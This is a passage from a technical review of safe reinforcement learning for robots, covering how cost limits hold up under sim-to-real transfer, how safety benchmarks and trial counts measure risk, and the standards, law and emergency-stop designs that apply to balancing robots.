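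Caution is harder to undo when it comes from the robot's own early training. Mani and colleagues used CPO to train a simulated hand to turn a pen, with a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, and the hand learned not to move at all. Resetting part or all of a network can make a robot explore again, but in their tests with another algorithm, resets led to many more failures during training and little improvement in performance.

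A robot can also reuse a policy together with a safety representation learned from past data. When Mani and colleagues transferred both from the button-pressing task, the robot learned faster than with the policy alone. Fine-tuning the representation sped up learning further and improved compliance with the cost limit. They also trained three simulated walking and hopping robots, for which failure meant falling, but all three learned from scratch, so the transfer result does not extend to falls.

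## Keeping the limit when the physics changes

A policy that met its cost limit in the source task can exceed it in the target task if friction, mass or contact behavior differs. The guarantees for SQRL and SaGui's guide don't cover this case because they assume the physics relevant to safety stays the same.

The physics most often changes when a policy moves from a simulator to a real robot. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the two respond to the same action. Part of this gap comes from wrong numbers, such as a simulated friction coefficient of 0.8 for a floor whose real coefficient is 0.3. The rest comes from effects the simulator leaves out, such as a film of water or the way a tyre deforms in a turn. Engineers can deal with wrong numbers by trying many values, but this doesn't add the missing effects.

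### A limit that holds only on average

In domain randomisation, the program draws the physical parameters ξ of each simulated world at random, so the policy has to work across a range of frictions, masses and motor strengths. Naik and colleagues' four-legged robot, for example, stopped falling on wet vinyl after training on a range of friction values. With a cost limit, the training problem becomes

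maximise E_ξ[ J_R(π, ξ) ] subject to E_ξ[ J_C(π, ξ) ] ≤ d

where J_R and J_C are the policy's total reward and cost in the world with parameters ξ. The limit applies to the average over worlds, but the robot works in only one of them. Suppose the simulator has five equally likely floors, and a gait never falls on four of them but falls in 4% of episodes on the most slippery. The average is 0.8%, within a limit of 1%. In a building with the slippery floor, the robot falls four times as often as the limit allows.

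A policy can also break the limit in the real world after meeting it in every simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions, each of which may lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost. In every simulator, the bold action leads there with a probability of, say, 0.6 and the cautious one with a probability of 0.5. In the real world, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. If the limit corresponds to a probability of 0.6, training selects the bold action, although only the cautious one meets the limit in the real world.

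A wider range of parameters doesn't necessarily help. In a simulated race car task, widening the range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't keep the policy within its limit in the test simulator.

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U of possible dynamics, and the policy must meet the limit in all of them:

maximise min over U of J_R, subject to max over U of J_C ≤ d

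This would reject the gait that falls in 4% of episodes on one floor. But the program has to search for the worst dynamics during training, and the dynamics that give the lowest reward may not give the highest cost. The result also depends heavily on what the designer puts in U. If U includes even one floor of polished ice, the robot has to meet the limit there too, which may make it shuffle on every floor.

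### Bounding the cost in the real world

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation", keeps the average over worlds but adds a penalty for actions whose results are uncertain. It starts from a bound on the real cost:

J_C(real) ≤ E_ξ[ J_C(ξ) ] + γL/(1 − γ) × E_ξ[ D(ξ, real) ]

D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is roughly how far the simulated outcomes would have to shift to match the real ones. The average covers the states the policy visits in simulation. L is the largest rate at which future cost changes as the state changes. With γ = 0.99, L = 0.1 and an average distance of 0.02, the second term is about 0.2. A policy with a simulated cost of 4.9 could have a real cost of up to 5.1 and break a limit of 5.

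Nobody can calculate D before using the robot, because that requires the real dynamics. As and colleagues therefore estimate it from how much several simulators disagree. From the same state and action, n simulators with different parameters each predict the next state, and the program adds up the variances of the predictions over all the state's components. This sum, v, raises the cost:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

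Here λ sets the degree of pessimism and is separate from the multiplier that enforces the limit. Suppose one simulator predicts that a robot's next speed will be 0.2 metres per second and another predicts 0.8. The mean is 0.5, each prediction is 0.3 away from it, and the population variance is 0.3² = 0.09. With λ = 2, this adds 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 to the step's cost, even if nothing has gone wrong in either simulator. If the predictions were 0.4 and 0.6, the variance would be 0.01 and the added cost would be 0.02.

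The algorithm changes only how the program collects simulated experience:

1. Draw a set of simulated worlds and start an episode in each.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action and carry it out in that world.
3. Run the same action from the same state in n other simulators, and calculate v from their predictions.
4. Store the step with the cost c̃ instead of c, and continue from the world's own next state.
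5. Train the policy on the stored steps with any algorithm for CMDPs.

In three simulated walking and running tasks, eight simulators per step were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and training with up to 32 was only slightly slower than training with ordinary domain randomisation.

### The theorem and the penalty used in practice

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit on the penalised cost also meets the original limit in the real world. The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the penalised limit, that D is always finite, and that future cost never changes faster than the rate L. The last assumption is a strong one for a walking robot. Near the point of no return, a slightly larger tilt can decide whether the robot falls, so L, and therefore the required penalty, may be very large.

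The theorem applies to a penalty based on the largest true distance D, but the algorithm uses λv. A second result connects them. With high probability,

D ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where ε measures how far the real dynamics may be from the average simulated ones. The last two terms shrink as n grows, but the term with ε stays however many simulators the program runs. The result also requires the simulators' predictions to be spread out by at least some minimum amount at every state and action. Without that requirement, simulators that all made the same mistake would produce a variance of zero.

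The measure ε is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the real world can produce an outcome that has zero probability in the simulators. The result therefore gives no protection against a kind of slip that never happens in any simulator.

Since the constants are unknown, an engineer has to choose λ by trial. The researchers first measure v in simulation and pick a range of λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then deploy the real robot with the largest value and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first deployment is safe only if that largest value is large enough, which depends on how well the engineer knows the simulator's accuracy. Later deployments recover performance by using real trials to help set the final λ.

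### Results on a walking robot and a race car

On a Unitree Go1, the policy had to follow commands to walk and turn. The safety cost was 1 for each step in which any joint moved past 75% of its angle limit in either direction, because extreme joint angles can make the legs collide. Each policy trained in simulation for about an hour and was then tested ten times on the real robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly broke it on the robot. Those trained with SPiDR met it in both, with about the same loss of reward on the real robot. The pattern was the same when PPO replaced SAC.

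With SPiDR, the robot also completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, a robust method, it followed the commands in 12% of trials (standard error 4.8 percentage points) and fell in the others. This comparison favours SPiDR, because RAMU trained in a single simulated world, without domain randomisation.

The second robot was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. A collision counted more towards the car's limit if the car was moving faster. In five trials per policy, the car stayed within the limit with SPiDR at λ = 45 and exceeded it with domain randomisation. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because the domain randomisation policy drove faster and often overshot the goal.

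A simpler remedy is to train with a stricter limit and leave the cost unchanged. On the race car, this reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the limit, even with a training limit of zero, which the training algorithm could not meet even in simulation. A stricter limit also applies the same caution everywhere, whereas the variance penalty is high only where the simulators give different results.

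The trials on real robots support the claim that SPiDR reduces violations after transfer, but they test only joint angles and collisions, so they don't show whether a policy trained this way would slip less on ice.

### Disturbed actions as a stand-in for new physics

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) builds on SaGui, in which a guide learns safe behaviour without a task and later protects a student. The paper trains the guide in one simulated world but disturbs its actions, which makes the robot respond as if its physics had changed. For example, a forward push of 30 N accelerates a 10 kg robot at 3 metres per second squared, but a 15 kg robot at only 2. A disturbance that cuts the push on the lighter robot to 20 N also lowers its acceleration to 2, so a guide that copes with the weakened push has had some practice at controlling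 a heavier robot.

The researchers try three kinds of disturbance, each with a weight α:

- Random noise: the robot carries out (1 − α) times the guide's action plus α times a random one.
- An adversary: a second policy, trained to maximise cost, supplies the other action.
- An entropy bonus: the guide earns extra reward for varying its own actions.

Disturbances can reproduce only changes that the motors could have caused. If throttle runs from −1 (full braking) to 1, an adversary with a weight of 0.35, the highest in the tests, can turn full braking into 0.65 × (−1) + 0.35 × 1 = −0.30, which leaves the robot with 30% of its braking. If tyre grip limits braking, a drop in the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.1 leaves only 12.5% of the braking.

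This work's theorem keeps the three conditions of SaGui's theorem but allows the physics to change, as long as the target's possible dynamics differ by a bounded amount. Then, for some distance δ, any policy that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the source's is also safe under all the target's possible dynamics.

This is of limited use because an engineer who doesn't know the target's dynamics can't calculate δ. There is no general formula for the α that would achieve it, and a policy that is safe over such a wide range may not exist, or may do nothing. As with SaGui, the theorem does not cover the student.

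Zubia and colleagues tested the guides on a small simulated robot among hazards, varying its mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values in 64 combinations. Friction here is a force that slows the robot, so the tests did not vary how much sideways force a foot or tyre could carry. The table shows the highest expected cost over the 64 combinations for guides trained with random noise.

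| Environment | Cost limit | No noise | α = 0.23 | α = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805.1 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Five relocated hazards | 8 | 862.6 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases, relocated | 25 | 536.9 | 286.2 | 859.0 |

Noise made the guide safe in the easiest environment and much safer in the second, although the worst case there was still more than ten times the limit. In the hardest environment, the worst case was higher with the stronger noise than with none. The figures come from a single batch of guides, so they aren't enough to tell which α is best.

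The researchers then used a guide trained with α = 0.29 to teach a student in the second environment, with 1.5 times the normal mass and half the normal friction. The student's training was almost free of violations from the start, unlike training with an ordinary SaGui guide. But a safe guide did not always keep the student safe. In the easiest environment, the guide with a worst-case cost of 3.2 protected a student exceptionally poorly under some of the changed dynamics, possibly because a very cautious guide provides little experience that helps the student learn. All these results come from simulation.

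### Loosening restrictions as evidence arrives

Instead of preparing for every possible world, a robot can start cautiously in the real one and relax as it learns. An early version is Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, who limited the torque of a robot arm while its policy adapted. They assume that the damage from an unsafe action rises in proportion to the torque limit T, and require

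p × T ≤ D_safe

where p is the share of steps on which the robot breaks a safety condition and D_safe is the permitted expected damage. With D_safe = 0.5, the arm could use 1 newton-metre (Nm) if half its steps were unsafe and 2 Nm if a quarter were.

A new policy or a higher torque limit may make the robot less safe, so before setting the next torque limit, the program adds to p the largest increase that each change is likely to cause. In simulation, leaving out either increase caused the expected damage to exceed its limit.

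The real robot, a PR2, had to swirl a cup of almonds without tipping it. In five repeated experiments, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds over 8.3 minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. The real arm had much more friction than the simulated one, so Held and colleagues had to raise the policy's torques by 30% and start with a limit of 1.8 Nm. This was above D_safe, which was 1.3, so the method did not guarantee that the first trial would stay within the permitted damage. The trial did stay within it, but could have exceeded it if more than about 72% of its steps had been unsafe.

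A torque limit suits a robot pushing a fixed object better than it suits a walking robot, whose legs need enough torque to hold the body up and recover from a stumble.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) instead adjusts how much risk the policy takes. An encoder summarises recent transitions in a latent variable z, much as Rapid Motor Adaptation infers the terrain from recent motion, and passes z to the policy and critics. The critics are distributional, so the policy can plan for bad outcomes while the estimate of z is poor and for more typical outcomes as the estimate improves.

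A policy without information about the physics it faces provably can't always act well. If the best action in the same state differs between two worlds, and the wrong choice loses at least δ in reward, a policy that can't tell the worlds apart loses at least δ/2 in one of them. More training data doesn't remove this loss. The same problem affects safety when a stride is safe on one floor and unsafe on another.

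Judging when the estimate is good enough could be difficult on a slippery floor. The encoder multiplies together one Gaussian (bell-shaped) estimate per transition, so each new transition narrows the combined estimate. Unless the encoder learns to give gentle steps very wide estimates, a hundred such steps could make the robot act less cautiously without providing any information about its grip.

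### Guarantees for a simplified model

Engineers also create a gap on purpose when they train on a simplified model. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study systems in which an inner part affects an outer part but not the other way round. A quadrotor's tilt affects where it flies, for example, but its position doesn't affect how it tilts. The policy trains as if the quadrotor took on any commanded tilt instantly. On the full system, a conventional controller tracks the command with some error. The theorem gives

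P(safe throughout) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

where δ is the failure probability allowed in training, e₀ is the initial tracking error and D is the total change in the commands. Poorer tracking means a higher α or β, and L measures how strongly an error in tilt affects the flight. If L = 0.1, e₀ = 0.02, βD = 0.08 and α = 0.5, the transfer costs at most 2 percentage points of safety. An engineer who wants the robot to be safe in 97% of episodes would then train with a δ of 1%.

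Rabiei and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with many controller settings, testing each from 100 starting conditions. The quadrotor crossed its boundary only with slow, weakly damped controllers.

This kind of bound would be hard to use for walking. The ground pushes back on the legs, so the inner part no longer evolves independently. D grows with every stride, and over a long walk the guaranteed probability could drop to zero. The theorem also assumes that the simplified model is correct apart from the tracking error, so it doesn't cover a change in friction. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach with control barrier functions, adding an explicit margin for the mismatch between two systems.

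### How much pessimism a robot can afford

Each of these margins restricts what the robot can do. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps, each with a variance of 0.09, under a total cost limit of 25. With λ = 2, the penalties add up to 18 and leave 7 for real harm. With λ = 3, they add up to 27, so the robot has to move differently or less, even if walking would have been safe. Simulators usually give similar predictions for a robot that stands still, so too much pessimism favours not moving.

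In a simulated balancing task, As and colleagues saw a mild version of this. A λ of 0.6 kept the policy within its limit for every range of motor strengths they tried, but the policy earned somewhat less reward. The loss was small in other tasks. Han and Feng's method and Adaptive Shielding need less pessimism because they identify the robot's current physics, but this advantage depends on the identification being correct.

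### When every simulator is wrong in the same way

Pessimism based on disagreement fails when all the simulators are wrong in the same way, which can happen even if their friction varies. The earlier stride, with the leg tilted 20 degrees, needs a friction coefficient of about 0.36. If the simulated coefficients range from 0.4 to 1.0, the foot holds in every simulator, so the uncertainty about friction adds nothing to the penalty. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.2, the foot slips. If the range started at 0.1 and all values were equally likely, the foot would slip in about 29% of the simulators, and the stride would incur a penalty.

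Unmovable objects cause a similar problem. If every simulated box can move, the simulators may predict different sliding speeds, but none will predict that the box stays still. The penalty for pushing a bolted cabinet is then no higher than for pushing a box that looks the same. And if the simulators don't model motor temperature, v contains no term for it, so overheating adds no penalty however long the robot pushes.

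Penalising disagreement about one quantity can still protect against an error in another. In one of SPiDR's simulated tests, a four-legged robot trained with fixed friction and varying motor strength, then ran with the friction coefficient lowered by up to 0.95. It stayed within its joint-angle limit, probably because the penalty for uncertain motor strength had made it more careful. In the simulated race car task, the training model left out tyre forces that the test model included, and SPiDR was the only method to meet the limit. These results are encouraging, but the protection depends on the penalty for one uncertainty making the policy cautious in the states where the other error matters.

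*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) argues that policies become brittle when they rely on a fixed list of physical parameters. Its encoder learns how changes in dynamics affect the results of actions, and it outperformed parameter-based methods in simulation when unlisted parameters changed. This could help a robot adapt once an unfamiliar effect appears in its motion. But for the penalty to apply before the first slip or overheated motor, an engineer has to include the effect in at least some of the simulators.

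## How safety is tested and what the tests can show

Safety tests, like training simulators, can leave out hazards that a robot may meet in use. If a test has no slippery floors and doesn't count falls, a policy can get a perfect score and still fall on ice.

### What the benchmarks count

Researchers tested SaGui, Adaptive Shielding and several other methods on OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019), a set of simulated tasks, or on its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the original tasks, in which three simple robots (Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo) reach goals, press buttons or push a box. A robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a fragile vase, fixed pillar or moving obstacle, or presses the wrong button. By default, the cost is 1 for each unsafe step, regardless of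 speed or force.

The hazard zones are circles on the floor with no physical effect, so a policy can learn to avoid them without learning anything about slipping. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo to stay upright even when its actions are random, and none of the costs counts a fall. The layout changes in every episode, so a policy can't memorise a route, but the standard tasks don't vary friction.

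The pillars are the closest equivalent to a bolted cabinet, but the easier pushing tasks have only one, and the robot gets no safety penalty for touching it.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added more robots, camera input, speed limits for running robots and joint limits for robot hands. The costs for exceeding these limits don't measure slips or falls. Kwon and colleagues had to vary friction themselves in their tests. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets researchers disturb a robot's commands, sensor readings and inertial properties such as mass, which comes closer to testing hidden parameters.

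Zhong, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-Push*, provide four pushing tasks. A small wheeled robot crosses a maze of movable boxes, delivers boxes or clears them from an area, and a ship travels through broken ice. One of the scores for the maze and the ship measures how little effort goes into moving objects:

effort score = m₀l₀ / (m₀l₀ + Σ mᵢlᵢ)

Here m₀ and l₀ are the robot's mass and the distance it travels, and mᵢ and lᵢ are the mass of object i and the distance it moves. For example, a 10 kg robot that travels 6 m and pushes a 5 kg box for 2 m scores 60/70, or about 0.86. Zhong and colleagues assume a single friction coefficient for the whole environment, so the coefficient cancels out of the formula and the score is about 0.86 on both ice and rubber.

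Like Song and colleagues' measure of physical work, the score doesn't count pushing against a fixed object, because an object that doesn't move has an lᵢ of zero. A second score compares the robot's path with the shortest one, but it misses this pushing too, because leaning on a wall doesn't lengthen the path. The robot also doesn't have to find out which objects can move, because its observations show movable and fixed objects separately, which Zhong and colleagues list as a limitation.

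A policy can also score high for effort while failing its task. In simulations with three boxes to deliver, a PPO policy delivered only 8% of the boxes but scored 0.997 for effort, while a method designed for pushing delivered all of them and scored 0.987.

Newer benchmarks model physical harm more closely. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage during manipulation, and *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) is a safety benchmark for vision-language-action models. *CRAX* (2026) runs navigation and walking tasks on graphics processors to speed up safety experiments. Shi and colleagues built a test set for falls because earlier studies often reported only a few. Its 72 standing tests combine three push strengths from 350 to 750 N, eight directions and three points of contact.

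A benchmark for both slipping and unmovable objects would need floors of unknown friction, robots that can fall, and objects that look identical but include some that are fixed in place. Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and Bench-Push each lack at least two of these.

### Violation rates and harm during training

A violation rate can be a share of steps or a share of episodes, and the two can differ widely. Suppose two robots each run 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. One spends 20 steps in a hazard zone in every episode, while the other spends 200 steps there in 10 episodes and none in the rest. Both robots break the limit on 2% of steps, but the first does so in every episode and the second in only 10% of them. Steps are the better unit for harm that accumulates, such as motor heat, and episodes are better for falls.

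Neither figure for a finished policy includes the harm done during training, so Ray and colleagues also report the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. Their cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a rate of 0.025. At that rate, a 10-million-step training run for Point or Car would include 250,000 unsafe steps, and a 100-million-step run for Doggo would include 2.5 million.

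The cost rate makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but a long run can dilute early harm. If a robot falls 1,000 times in its first million steps and never again, its cost rate is 0.001 at that point and 0.0001 after 10 million steps, although the repair bill is the same. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also note that a run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one. For a real robot, the total number of falls is more useful.

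Ray and colleagues also proposed two tests of transfer. One changes only the safety requirements, and the other changes only the task. Neither changes the physics, so a robot could pass both and still fall on a more slippery floor. A test of Song and colleagues' proposal would have to change the friction and count falls from the robot's first step in the target task.

### How the limit changes the ranking

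Researchers usually rank the methods that meet the cost limit by reward and place the rest below them, so the winner depends on the limit. Ji and colleagues trained several methods on a task in which Car drives to a goal, with a limit of 25 per episode. The table shows which method wins at three limits, based on their results. Reward is relative to PPO without a limit. TRPO is a forerunner of PPO, and RCPO is another method that uses a multiplier.

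| Cost limit | Highest-reward method within the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | PPO with a multiplier | 0.43 | 9.8 |
| 25 | RCPO | 0.55 | 21.5 |
| 30 | TRPO with a multiplier | 0.82 | 27.3 |

TRPO with a multiplier ranks below PPO with a multiplier when the safety limit is 25, but above it when the limit is 30, even though neither policy has changed. The order depends on a difference of two or three unsafe steps per episode, and the averages come from only a few training runs.

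The comparison also depends on how the algorithm is implemented. Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of constrained policy optimisation on the same task, and the average cost ranged from 1.25 to 2.49 times the limit.

All the policies in the table were trained for a limit of 25, and retraining them for a new limit could change the order again. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, reports results under four limits on motor power. With constrained policy optimisation, the hands played less accurately under the two stricter limits. With another algorithm, CUP, they played least accurately under the loosest limit. Neither algorithm met the strictest limit by the end of training.

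A limit can also be too strict to distinguish between methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes a test with a limit of 20 on every Safety-Gymnasium task. On the pushing and button tasks, rewards fell to near zero for all four methods. Reporting reward and cost at several limits would show such cases. It would also let an engineer look up the results at the limit that matters for a particular robot.

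### How many trials are enough

A robot that never fails in a test may still fail often in use. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
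| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a robot completes n trials without a fall, the upper 95% confidence limit on its fall rate is about 3/n, which is a good approximation for more than about 20 trials. To show with this confidence that a robot falls in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, an engineer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a fall. At two minutes each, they take 100 hours. If the robot falls once, the engineer needs about 4,700 trials in total.

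Tests on real robots are usually far smaller. Zhong and colleagues ran three physical trials per configuration, and *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* reports five per setting. A robot that fails almost half the time could still pass all five trials.

When some trials fail, the estimated success rate has both an upper and a lower bound. The robot that judged whether to push a box made 15 of 20 decisions correctly, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%, so the test barely rules out random guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time.

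Comparing two policies is harder still. Suppose one falls in 1 of 20 trials and the other in 5 of 20. If both were equally prone to falling, a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time, so the second policy's fivefold higher fall rate is only weak evidence that it is more dangerous.

Simulation makes it easy to run many trials. *ROOF* (2026), a study of humanoids that stand up beneath an obstacle, used 512 trials for each kind of obstacle and 1,024 on open ground. But the simulator applied no pushes or sensor noise during these trials, so the results are weak evidence of how often the robot would succeed with either. A real-world test on only one kind of floor is limited in the same way. If a robot crosses dry carpet safely 3,000 times, the 0.1% bound on its failure rate applies only to dry carpet.

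The trials must also match the claim being made. A thousand trials of one policy give a precise failure rate for that policy, but training again with the same method could produce a policy that fails more often. A claim about the method requires many training runs, but *OmniPiano*, like Ray and colleagues, used three per setting.

Engineers can find failures faster by making the test harder, as Shi and colleagues did with their pushes. To estimate how often the robot would fall in ordinary work, engineers also need to know how often such pushes happen in the workplace. If a robot falls after 20% of hard pushes and receives one every 50 hours, it will fall about once every 250 hours.

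### Standards and law

Few of these research measures correspond directly to what safety standards require. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other its integration into a workplace, and the revision includes limits on force and pressure for contact with people. ISO has proposed a separate standard for balancing robots, which need active control to balance, explaining that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around. Balancing robots are also excluded from ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, and from another ISO draft for industrial mobile robots. ISO 13482 covers robots outside industry.

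ISO listed the separate standard, ISO 25785-1, as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it had sent a committee draft out for consultation, so the requirements could still change. The German standards body DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard in Europe.

The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home. It also leaves out hazards from extreme climates and freezers, where icy floors are most likely. A second part will deal with how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

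Standards are usually voluntary, but the EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is law. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then the older Machinery Directive governs new machines. The regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. An ordinary walking policy may not count as a safety function, but a learned monitor that triggers an emergency stop could. It is less clear whether a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts as self-evolving.

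### Independent limits and emergency stops

Engineers want protection that doesn't depend on the learned policy because a policy and its safety critic can fail together. Both may have learned from the same simulator and use the same sensors, so an unfamiliar floor can mislead both. A force limit in a robot arm's motor controller or a temperature cutoff in a motor still works when the policy and critic are both wrong. For example, the cutoff on the Open Ant's knee shut the motor down while the command to push continued.

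Separate layers are also easier to test. Suppose a robot's policy commands too much force in 1% of pushes, and a separate force limit fails to stop it in 1 of every 1,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the robot applies too much force in 1 of every 100,000 pushes. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 300,000 pushes without a failure. Testing the layers separately at roughly the same confidence would take about 300 failure-free trials for the policy and 3,000 for the limit. The calculation doesn't hold if both layers use the same force sensor, because one fault could then disable both.

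A leg is harder to protect this way, because a cutoff in a knee motor saves the motor but removes the leg's support.

An emergency stop can make a humanoid robot fall. On a robot arm bolted to the floor, the simplest stop cuts the power and applies the brakes. A humanoid would collapse without power, and brakes that lock its joints help only if its weight is over its feet, which is often not the case mid-step. A rigid robot with its centre of mass 1 m up, already leaning 2 degrees past the edge of its foot, would reach 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from a supplier that takes part in the ISO work, identifies this loss of stability as a central design problem.

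The alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot keeps its power until it has sat or knelt down. Industrial machines already use stops that brake under power before switching off. But on a balancing robot, the stop relies on sensors, motors and a balance controller, any of which may be the part that failed. An engineer could add a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, three seconds. This guarantees that the motors stop, but the robot will fall if it hasn't reached a stable position by then, so people still need to stay out of the area where it could land.

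The controlled stop must also begin while the robot can still complete it. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes a learned value for this purpose, which would make a neural network part of the emergency stop. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 stops end in a fall, an engineer would need about 3,000 test stops without a fall, spread across the gaits and floors expected in use.
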